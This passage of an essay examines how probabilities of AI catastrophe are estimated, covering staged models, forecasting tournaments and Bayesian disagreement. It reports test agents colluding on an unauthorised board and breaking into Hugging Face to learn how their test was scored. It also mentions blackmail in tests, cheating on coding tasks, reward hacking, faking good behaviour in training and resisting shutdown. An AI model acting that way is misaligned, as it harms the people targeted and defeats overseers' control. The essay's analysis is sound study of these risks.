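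This doesn't prove that his answer is wrong. If 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 already allow for the earlier failures, as he says they do, then his beliefs imply a risk of 2.6 percent. If they don't, the risk could be higher, but the probability that several events all happen can't exceed the probability of the least likely one. So even if all five figures were unconditional probabilities, and the failures were as closely correlated as possible, the risk could not exceed 30 percent. To reach near-certainty from his model, someone would have to dispute the figures themselves.

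Harms also argues that the list of stages leaves out some routes to catastrophe. People might use an obedient superintelligence to kill everyone on purpose. One power-hungry system might get a weapon that all the well-behaved systems together could not stop. Or humans might gradually lose control as they compete with machines, without any takeover. Bentham's Bulldog leaves deliberate misuse out of his five stages but gives it a probability of about 8 percent, so he considers it three times as dangerous as the route through them. Carlsmith's list has a similar gap, because an AI that gained power quietly and legally might never do the trillion dollars of damage that his list requires.

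Splitting a step into smaller ones should not change its overall probability. A forecaster who gives a step 40 percent and then divides it into three equally likely parts has to give each part about 74 percent. If she gives each part 50 percent because she has no strong opinion, the step's overall probability falls to 12.5 percent.

### Counting the ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity might survive AI. In a technical plateau, nobody builds extremely powerful AI because the science proves too hard. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. With alignment, powerful systems exist but have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. With oversight, people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity. The paper covers the next few thousand years and counts extinction, near-extinction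 and the loss of meaningful human choice as destruction.

They hope to make optimists explain how humanity will survive, where optimists usually only pick holes in stories of disaster. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), describes this as a reversal of the usual debate, because it starts from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and looks for outcomes that prevent it. But the arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's. Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the probability of destruction is again a product:

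P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(no alignment | neither plateau) × P(no oversight | none of the others)

If each of the four stories has a 50 percent chance of succeeding when the previous ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 6.25 percent. A pessimist who gives each story a 10 percent chance gets a 66 percent risk of destruction, and a strong optimist who gives each 90 percent gets 0.01 percent. The optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on each story and by a factor of 6,561 on destruction. Someone who has most faith in alignment might give the four stories 10, 20, 50 and 40 percent, a mixed case for which Cappelen and colleagues calculate a risk of 21.6 percent. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5 percent or so, because a lower figure requires being rather confident in particular stories.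 For example, if the two plateaus together have at most an 80 percent chance of saving humanity, keeping the risk to 5 percent requires alignment and oversight together to have at least a 75 percent chance of doing so once the plateaus have failed.

Near-certainty of destruction requires much more extreme estimates. For destruction to be 95 percent likely, each of the four survival stories must have about a 98.7 percent chance of failing, given that the others have failed. The pessimist's estimates are far lower, even though the pessimist thinks every story is a long shot. The conditional claim is somewhat easier to defend because it assumes that someone has built the AI, which leaves only alignment and oversight to prevent destruction. Each would then need about a 97.5 percent chance of failing for destruction to be 95 percent likely. The pessimist's figures put the chance of destruction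 in this case at 81 percent.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the four stories overlap in a way that makes 50 percent too high for each. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose half of the chance of successful oversight depends on aligned AI. Once alignment has failed, oversight has a 25 percent chance instead of 50, and the risk rises from 6.25 to 9.4 percent. If a third of the chance depends on alignment and another third on a ban, the risk is 10.4 percent. The formula already allows for this overlap, because its 50 percent is the chance of successful oversight after the other stories have failed. Grossi's objection, like Harms's, is that people who offer such a figure have probably not thought through what the earlier failures imply.

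His other objection lowers the estimated risk, because there may be survival stories that nobody has thought of. Adding a fifth, catch-all story with a 50 percent chance lowers the estimate to 3.1 percent. If the catch-all contains four separate stories with a 50 percent chance each, the estimate falls to 0.4 percent. So a person with no opinion, who answers every question with 50 percent, can end up anywhere between 0.4 and 10.4 percent. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a probability, or even a range, and probably none for giving destruction one.

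Leonard Dung, another commentator, points out that the list omits the possibility that aligned AI systems hold misaligned ones in check without human help. Every survival story missing from the list makes the calculated risk too high, so he thinks the method gives only an upper bound. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that the true risk is much lower. They compare themselves to a host who estimates whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. It would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list. The comparison gives limited support, because hosts know from experience why people miss parties, but nobody has observed whether a species survives the arrival of superintelligence.

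The stories can also interfere with each other. Grossi imagines that an early AI accident leads to a ban and research money dries up. Powerful AI arrives anyway some years later, when the methods for controlling it are out of date, so the attempted ban has made oversight less likely to work. *AI Survival Stories* describes the reverse case, in which a safety tool stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody feels any urgency about a ban, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same tool and destroys humanity. The chain rule can handle either case, but only if the forecaster estimates how likely oversight is to work after people have tried a ban and failed, rather than where nobody has tried one.

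### If everything has to go right

All the models so far treat catastrophe as conjunctive, meaning that it happens only if every one of several things happens. Nate Soares argues that ruin is disjunctive, so that any one of several failures is enough. According to the summary in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, his argument starts from the large number of groups working on advanced AI, any of which could cause the catastrophe. To prevent it, someone has to develop an aligned system and then use it quickly to remove the danger from all the others. Survival therefore depends on a series of things all going right:

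P(ruin) = 1 − P(B₁) × P(B₂ | B₁) × … × P(Bₙ | all the earlier ones)

where B₁, B₂ and so on are the things that survival requires.

If survival depends on meeting all six requirements, and each has a 50 percent chance of being met, the probability of survival is 1.6 percent and the probability of ruin is 98.4 percent. A person can therefore be about 95 percent sure of ruin without thinking that every safeguard is almost bound to fail. She could be mildly optimistic about each requirement, giving it a 61 percent chance of being met.

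The number of developers has a similar effect. Suppose ten groups each independently have a 26 percent chance of building an AI that kills everyone. The chance that at least one does so is 95 percent. But if all ten use much the same methods, their systems will probably all be safe or all be deadly, and in the extreme case the total risk is still 26 percent.

Yudkowsky's three criticisms also apply to a list of requirements for survival, where they suggest that the list understates the chance of surviving. A civilisation that has met the first three requirements has shown competence, so it should be more likely to meet the fourth. There may be ways to survive that skip some of the requirements. And a long enough list of middling probabilities can make survival look hopeless. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives most attention to the missing routes. Humanity muddled through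 earlier dangers without satisfying a list of conditions drawn up in advance, and many experts think it could do so again. Soares would reply that AI is different, because he expects alignment to be extremely difficult, AI to improve very quickly once it is powerful, and attempts to limit the damage to achieve little. If he is right, muddling through is not a separate route to survival. The argument for disjunctive ruin therefore depends on these expectations, and somebody who doubts them has little reason to accept his list.

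### Does uncertainty about the steps lower the risk?

Some people have argued that accounting for uncertainty about the figures in a staged model makes catastrophe look much less likely. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name Froolow, Bates surveyed 42 people in the AI risk community about steps adapted from Carlsmith's. He asked about the risk once advanced AI exists, with no deadline. Multiplying the typical answers together gave 18.7 percent. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each, he picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each step, and multiplied the answers together. About half of the simulations produced a risk below 3 percent, and about one in twenty produced a risk of 50 percent or more. His headline figure, 1.6 percent, is the geometric mean of the results.

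(To make the calculation possible, he changed answers of 100 percent to 99. Someone who had answered 100 percent to all six questions would have come out at 94 percent, just short of near-certainty.)

The low results outnumber the high ones because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent give a product of about 1.3 percent, and an answer of 100 percent at the last step leaves it unchanged. Bates borrowed the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who used it in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has found aliens in such a large galaxy.

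The main objection is to Bates's use of the geometric mean of the odds, a method clarified in the comments under *Dissolving AI Risk*. Imagine two bags of 1,000 balls, one with a single black ball and the other with 300. A woman tosses a coin to choose a bag, then draws a ball without looking at the rest. Her chance of drawing black is the ordinary average of 0.1 and 30 percent, or about 15 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gives 2 percent, and anyone who kept offering her bets on black at odds based on that figure would lose money over time. She has the bag with one black ball half the time, but she doesn't know when. Bates acknowledges that the ordinary average of his simulations is much higher than 1.6 percent, and puts it at perhaps 15.

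The geometric mean of odds can be a sensible way to pool several people's opinions, as with Ngo's subagents. But nobody holds the opinions that Bates averaged, because each simulated forecast combines answers from different respondents. In the Fermi paradox, the spread of the estimates matters because the question is how likely it is that there are no other civilisations, and the average number doesn't show that. If a galaxy has an even chance of containing ten billion civilisations or none, the average is five billion, but there is still a 50 percent chance that it contains none. This reason does not carry over to AI, because the probability of catastrophe is itself the average of the estimates.

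*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* replaces each of Carlsmith's six original figures with a range of possible values. Widening those ranges lowered the median result from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent but barely changed the mean. The paper also notes that if the model is reversed, so that catastrophe is inevitable unless people solve six problems, wider ranges raise the apparent risk. Being less sure of the inputs cannot make the world both safer and more dangerous, and the paper calls the effect an illusion.

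There is one kind of uncertainty that does change the mean. For two uncertain quantities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E stands for the average and the covariance, cov, is positive if x and y tend to be high together. In the earlier example of the hard and easy worlds, ordinary training and sophisticated methods each fail with an average probability of 0.3, and 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09. The covariance is 0.0625, so the probability that both fail is 0.1525. Bates drew every answer independently, and the Analytica model treats the steps as independent too, so both leave this term out. People who think alignment is hard will often also think a misaligned AI is hard to stop, and in that case both models understate the risk. Bates says himself that his method breaks down when the answers are correlated.

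Both projects are more useful for finding where people disagree. In Bates's survey, the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts gave much the same answers as everyone else except at one step, whether an AI that was already misbehaving would go on to overpower humanity. Non-experts gave people roughly an even chance of stopping it, while the self-described experts gave them about a one-in-four chance. The Analytica model was built in the hope of this kind of result. An earlier shared model had helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, after decades of stalemate, because it made people argue about specific assumptions.

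### How the choice of steps decides the answer

For each list of questions, the table shows the probability of catastrophe a person would arrive at by answering 50 percent to every question. The last column shows the answer she would have to give to every question to arrive at 95 percent.

| Way of dividing up the question | Catastrophe if every answer is 50% | Needed at every step for 95% |
|---|---|---|
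| Six premises that must all hold (Carlsmith) | 1.6% | 99.1% likely to hold |
| Five ways out that must all fail (Bentham's Bulldog) | 3.1% | 99.0% likely to fail |
| Four survival stories that must all fail (Cappelen and colleagues) | 6.3% | 98.7% likely to fail |
| Six requirements for survival (as in Soares's argument) | 98.4% | 61% likely to be met |

Her answers cannot all be right. If catastrophe happens only when Carlsmith's six premises hold, and survival happens only when six requirements are met, the two probabilities must add up to 100 percent, but hers add up to about 3 percent. Anyone who has worked through one list can check their answers by working through the other, and should revise them until the two probabilities add up to 100 percent. Few published estimates include this check.

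She could also divide her credence between the two lists. If she thinks each is equally likely to be the right description, and still answers 50 percent throughout, her probability of catastrophe is 50 percent, which only reflects the weights she chose. To reach 95 percent, she has to be about 96 percent sure that survival depends on the six requirements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, reports that people still dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the figures, so such high confidence in one structure needs a separate argument.

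An argument for near-certainty would have to show that catastrophe will happen unless several separate efforts all succeed. Carlsmith's model cannot settle this, because he assumed the opposite when he chose his premises. A list of requirements for survival cannot settle it either. Soares bases his list on claims about how AI systems develop and how their makers behave, so his case for near-certainty is only as strong as those claims.

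## Can evidence settle the number?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say a forecaster can convince a sceptic that a probability is right in only three ways: by counting how often similar things have happened, deriving the figure from a theory, or pointing to her own record of good forecasts. They think all three fail for extinction by AI.

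Estimating a probability by counting past cases requires a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to learn from. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of crashing from the records of other drivers in the same city, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by a fifth. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these cases shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths that AI has already caused would not help either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects that this would give a very low risk of extinction, but the estimate would cover only today's technology.

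A theory can sometimes make up for missing cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid wreck civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rate of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact must be to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. AI forecasters have nothing as reliable. Some estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming it must do about as many calculations as a brain. That assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people could control such an AI.

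The remaining evidence is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. She would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show from logarithmic scores that she is the worse forecaster. This figure depends on their assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1 percent, and about a hundred thousand forecasts are enough. If all the questions were about events that rare, roughly a thousand would be enough. A record is therefore more useful than they suggest, but they are still right to object that skill at forecasting elections doesn't show skill at forecasting superintelligence.

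They also suspect forecasters of overstating the risk. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts a probability of zero on something that then happens, so they think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has a reason to report a figure near the top of it. But she gets the best expected score by reporting the average of her range. As with the two bags of balls in Bates's case, the average is the right probability to bet on, even if most of the range lies below it.

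### Numbers without frequencies

Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, even with no past frequency to base them on. They object only to governments acting on probabilities of AI catastrophe. Shapira, though, accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024).

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, gives a better reply in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). Metaculus users had no clear reference class when they forecast whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They put the probability at 34 percent on 15 December 2021, 45 percent on 28 January and 70 percent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Two days before the last of these forecasts, Al Jazeera had published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade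 Ukraine". The forecasters' numbers were useful because they changed as evidence came in. Still, wars are common enough for forecasters to learn from earlier ones, and everyone found out within weeks who was right.

Hickman also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts of their own. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and one can ask by how much, and how they know. Their answer is that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom carries the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for governments, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, and an estimate of 0.01 percent has no more method behind it than one of 99 percent.

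### What two months of argument changed

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament to find out whether evidence and argument bring people's estimates together. The 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on short-range questions. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants were rewarded for persuading each other as well as for accuracy, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The AI experts disagreed even more among themselves, with a quarter giving 12 percent or more and a quarter giving 0.25 percent or less.

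One possible explanation was that the participants had not talked enough, or that nobody had made the case for danger well. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), tested this by bringing together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

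Sceptics and a concerned group forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Some of that small convergence had nothing to do with the arguments, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

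Afterwards each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of their disagreement. They also agreed that powerful AI is likely, with both groups putting the chance of AI that outperforms people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery.

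Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general. The study is more informative about what would close the gap. Participants suggested events that might happen by 2030, then estimated how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if that event happened. The table gives group medians for some of these events. Before considering them, the sceptics put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and the concerned group put it at 25 percent.

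| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of it | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens | Concerned: chance of it | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
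| Experts chosen by the concerned group agree that alignment is solved in principle | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

A theoretical solution to alignment would cut the concerned group's estimate by more than 90 percent but would not change the sceptics' estimate. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, and the independent testers' finding would raise their estimate tenfold. Whether the testers would report that finding was the best question for bringing the groups together, yet its answer would on average close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical pair. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Most of these forecasts took ten minutes each, and the medians are rough because each group had only 11 people.

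Mathematically, a sceptic also cannot expect evidence to convert her. A Bayesian's credence today must equal the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each is; otherwise she should change her mind now. A sceptic at 0.1 percent can therefore give at most a 10 percent chance to ever reaching 1 percent, and at most a 0.4 percent chance to ever reaching 25 percent. Someone at 10 percent can give at most a 10.5 percent chance to ever reaching 95 percent. Strong evidence could still turn up, even if they think it unlikely.

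### Does being right about AI progress help?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely and experts 8.6 percent. On three other tests of AI, experts had given the actual result 2 to 3.5 times the probability that superforecasters had.

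Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But all four results reflect language models improving faster than people expected, and if they count as one piece of evidence, the ratio is only about between 2 and 4 to 1. Outside AI, the experts overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

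The institute also found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been so far and how high they estimated the various risks by 2100. So nobody can yet defend a very high or very low P(doom) by pointing to the better forecasters. Forecasting skill may still be relevant, since 38 questions over three years are a small sample and most of them had nothing to do with AI.

The newest results concern timing. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a panel surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median chance of 80 percent that most of its members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, AI must outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, so the two groups now nearly agree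 on timing. But in 2023 the sceptics and the concerned already agreed that powerful AI was likely by 2100, and their estimates of the chance that it would cause a catastrophe still differed by a factor of 200.

### When two frameworks fit the same record

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on LessWrong in February 2026, offers a mathematical explanation for disagreements like this. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks all yield roughly the same figure from the available evidence. A framework is the set of concepts and causal assumptions a person uses to interpret evidence. The chance of a large asteroid striking the Earth is canonical, because everyone accepts the same laws of motion and each new observation of an orbit narrows the range. The essay claims that P(doom) is not canonical, even for ideal Bayesians with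 unlimited computing power.

Suppose one model predicts catastrophe once AI is strong enough, and another predicts safety. If both gave the record so far the same probability, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so by Bayes' rule the record doesn't change their relative odds. Another uneventful year won't change the odds either if it was equally likely under both models. The essay calls this evidential screening.

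More data of the same kind would not help, because of a problem that the economist Charles Manski studied, called partial identification. If 80 percent of people answer a survey, half of those say yes, and nothing is known about the people who refused, the true share of yes could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. Doubling the sample does not narrow that range if a fifth of people still refuse. Getting a single number requires an assumption about the people who refused. According to the essay, the record of AI so far is likewise consistent with a very wide range for P(doom), and each person's framework determines where in that range their estimate falls.

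The essay explains how a framework does this by comparing it to a programming language. One way to assign priors is to give shorter descriptions more probability, with each extra bit of length halving the prior. But an idea that is short in one language may be long in another. The essay uses Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as examples. Disaster through a deceptive AI is easy to state in Yudkowsky's terms but awkward to state in those of Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Each framework therefore gives higher priors to a different group of models.

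Averaging over many models does not necessarily bring the frameworks together. Suppose that one group of models makes catastrophe 90 percent likely and the other makes it 1 percent likely. If each framework favours its own group by one bit, or 2 to 1, their overall estimates are 60 and 31 percent. If each favours its own group by ten bits, the estimates are 89.9 and 1.1 percent. In general,

gap between the estimates = (p₁ − p₂) × (2ᵈ − 1) / (2ᵈ + 1)

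where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the two groups of models, and d is the number of bits by which each framework still favours its own group after counting the evidence.

This arithmetic is correct, but it leaves open how large d is. The essay relies on a theorem about programming languages, which implies that the head starts can differ by at most the length of a translation between the two languages. This is only an upper limit, so a long translation does not show that the head starts differ widely. The limit is also too high to usefully constrain the disagreement. Compressed English takes roughly one bit per letter, so even a one-sentence translation guide could allow a difference of a hundred bits, while moving someone from 1 to 99 percent takes only 13.3 bits.

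### Does ordinary evidence discriminate?

A commenter on LessWrong objected that people have far more evidence than the essay allows. Intelligent aliens whose planet had never suffered an impact would still know they were in danger if they saw an object the size of the Moon heading for it, because they understand physics. The commenter argued that the world is similarly full of evidence about algorithms, economics and geopolitics, that arguments about AI doom depend on all of it, and that an ideal reasoner could use it to settle the matter.

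The essayist replied that the aliens agree about the mechanism, while people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. The essayist is right that even a large amount of data can't decide between two views if both would have predicted it, but the reply assumes that both did. The essay's theorem also assumes this condition, which it calls evidential screening and defines as two models fitting the record equally well, so that the data leave the prior odds between them unchanged. Whether any actual pair of views about AI meets that condition is a question of fact. Someone who expects training to produce stubborn goals and someone who expects it to produce obedient tools should predict different results for many experiments that researchers can run now.

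The essay goes too far when it claims that even a thousand years of safe AI would never wash out the priors. If a model gives catastrophe a 1 percent chance every year, it gives a thousand safe years a chance of about 1 in 23,000. Such a record would therefore shift the odds by a factor of about 23,000 toward a model that predicts no danger. If Thomas (2024) is right in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival does not bias the record, Tegmark and Bostrom's worry about survivors does not weaken this evidence. People's survival until now, however, is no evidence against "If anyone builds it, everyone dies," because that claim makes no prediction about the years before anyone builds superintelligence.

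The essay's other mathematical argument is about definitions, and applies to catastrophe defined as "the permanent loss of humanity's potential". Nobody can confirm that a loss is permanent by watching for a limited time, since people might recover later. Any computer program that sorts simulated futures into doomed and safe has to stop at some point, so it will get some of them wrong. The essay proves this, and also proves that lowering the minimum error requires a longer program. But for a program of 300 bits the minimum is only around 1 in 10⁹⁰, give or take a constant factor, so it cannot explain a disagreement between 1 percent and 90 percent. It is also possible to know the probability of something nobody could confirm. If a coin toss decides whether a wandering point drifts left or right for ever, the chance that it ends up permanently on the left is exactly a half. Nor does the proof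 affect the claim that everyone will die by 2100, because somebody could check that claim in 2100.

### When one event moves people apart

Two people can also learn the same fact and update in opposite directions. The essay's example is an AI that finds a large number of unknown security flaws. One person concludes that AI is advancing faster than people can control it, and raises her estimate of the risk. Another expects the discovery to prompt regulators to act before anything worse happens, and lowers his. They can do this consistently only if they disagree about how likely such a discovery is in a world headed for catastrophe and in a safe one. Otherwise, Bayes' rule would multiply both their odds by the same factor.

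Rosenberg and colleagues found what may be a real case of the same evidence moving two groups' estimates in opposite directions. They asked participants how the risk of existential catastrophe would change if, before 2030, there were two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. After an hour's thought, the median sceptic said this would raise the risk from 0.1 to 1.3 percent, while the concerned group's median was 17 percent if it happened and 23 percent if it did not. But in a ten-minute version of the question, both groups' estimates went up, to 0.3 percent for the sceptics and 37 percent for the concerned group. The opposite updates may therefore depend on the wording of the question, or on which few people were near the median.

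How much such events matter depends on how common they are. The essay treats the gap between two frameworks as a random walk, in which each new fact narrows or widens it by one step. If the gap starts at ten steps and 40 percent of facts widen it, it closes after 50 facts on average. If 49 percent do, it takes 500. If 60 percent do, the chance that it ever closes is less than 2 percent. As the share approaches one half, the waiting time grows in inverse proportion to the distance from one half, not "superexponentially" as the essay says. Nobody has measured what share of facts about AI widen the gap.

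The claim of permanent disagreement also conflicts with the essay's own assumptions. Its ideal reasoners consider every model a computer could run, so neither gives the other's models a probability of zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that reasoners like this can each be certain that they will eventually agree if evidence keeps coming forever. A weaker claim is still worrying, which is that agreement could take longer than people have, and the evidence that finally produces it could be the catastrophe itself.

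The essay recommends that rivals agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on what seeing it would mean. One suggested event is an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources. The sceptics and the concerned spent eight weeks trying to do something similar. Their modest success suggests that such events are hard to find, though it does not show that none exist.

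### The breach of Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

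How should this change someone's estimate of the chance that superintelligence built with present methods would end in catastrophe? Suppose two people both start at 20 percent. One has a control framework, in which AI keeps escaping human control in worlds that end in catastrophe, so breaches are a bad sign. The other has a warning framework, in which AI in those worlds hides its abilities until it is too late, while early, visible accidents help people survive. The likelihoods in the table are invented for illustration.

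| Framework | Chance of such a breach if catastrophe is coming | Chance of such a breach if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Credence after the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Warning | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 11% |

They agreed before the breach and are now 32 points apart, although neither has made a mistake. The breach also gives them little reason to prefer one framework to the other. Its overall chance beforehand was 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 28 percent, under the control framework and 36 percent under the warning framework. The ratio of these chances is about 0.8, close to the 1 that evidential screening requires. Someone who had thought the two frameworks equally plausible would now assign the control framework a probability of 44 percent, and her credence in catastrophe would rise only from 20 to 25 percent.

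A better test would be an event to which the frameworks assign more widely differing probabilities. Suppose the control framework gives a 60 percent chance that within two years an AI will escape and its developer will be unable to stop it for a week, and the warning framework gives a 10 percent chance. Her credence in the control framework would rise from 44 to 82 percent if this happened and fall to 26 percent if it didn't. Either result would do much to help her decide between the frameworks, but it would leave her far from near-certainty of catastrophe. Even someone completely sure of the control framework would put the chance of catastrophe at 43 percent after such an escape.

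All these results depend on the invented likelihoods, and the breach could be strong evidence under different ones. It would be more convincing evidence if the people arguing about it had published their own likelihoods beforehand.

### Is the case for doom unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues, whose own company, Mechanize, will destroy the world according to its critics, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of never making a prediction that could prove wrong. In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by AI, including blackmail in tests, cheating at coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They say one would expect this behaviour if AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of it is recognisably human, and also rare, since millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting to kill anyone.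 Yudkowsky and Soares discount AI's friendly behaviour, because companies train AI to sound friendly and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues object that, by this reasoning, someone who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

Under Bayes' rule, if an observation would raise someone's credence in a theory, its absence has to lower it. Suppose the theory of alien drives gives a 90 percent chance of seeing behaviour like the six examples by now, and its rival gives 50 percent. Seeing the behaviour favours the theory by 1.8 to 1, and not seeing it would have favoured the rival by 5 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore count the bad behaviour as evidence for their theory only if they accept that they would have been less confident without it.

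Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that an argument can be sound without experiments to back it. If the danger comes from systems able to deceive the people who train them, it may not appear until such systems exist, and it is legitimate for a theory to predict this. People can already describe how an AI might fake good behaviour during training, even if current systems could not do it. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it implies that weak systems would look much the same whether or not the theory is true. Badly behaved chatbots are therefore hardly any evidence for it, just as friendly ones are no evidence against it.

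The charge also applies to Barnett and colleagues. They expect developers to make AI safe the way they made cars and planes safe, by observing problems and fixing them. A failure then counts as work in progress until somebody fixes it, and as a success for the method afterward. They say the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking, in which an AI finds an unintended way to get a good score. Agents that break into a company to learn how a test is scored fit that description well, but their behavior is equally consistent with alien drives. Neither side has shown that it expected 700 agents to do this together.

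Their optimism is also hard to test for the systems that matter most. They predict that AI will pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but cannot take over the world, and that people will use this time to correct their mistakes. Developers can show that a method corrects weaker systems, but they cannot show in advance that it will still work on a system strong enough to defeat them.

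Someone who holds that weak systems are no guide to strong ones may be right, but she then can't use evidence from weak systems to move from 1 percent to 99 percent. All 13 bits needed for that move have to come from the argument itself.

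## Why do Yudkowsky and Soares call the outcome predictable?

Yudkowsky and Soares make that argument in their book and its online supplement. Yudkowsky had already made it in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI) that he calls a poorly organised list of rants. The argument rests on three premises.

1. Training does not fix what a system ends up wanting.
2. Few goals leave room for humans when something far more capable than humans pursues them.
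3. Nobody can correct the first serious failure, because it kills the people who would have to correct it.

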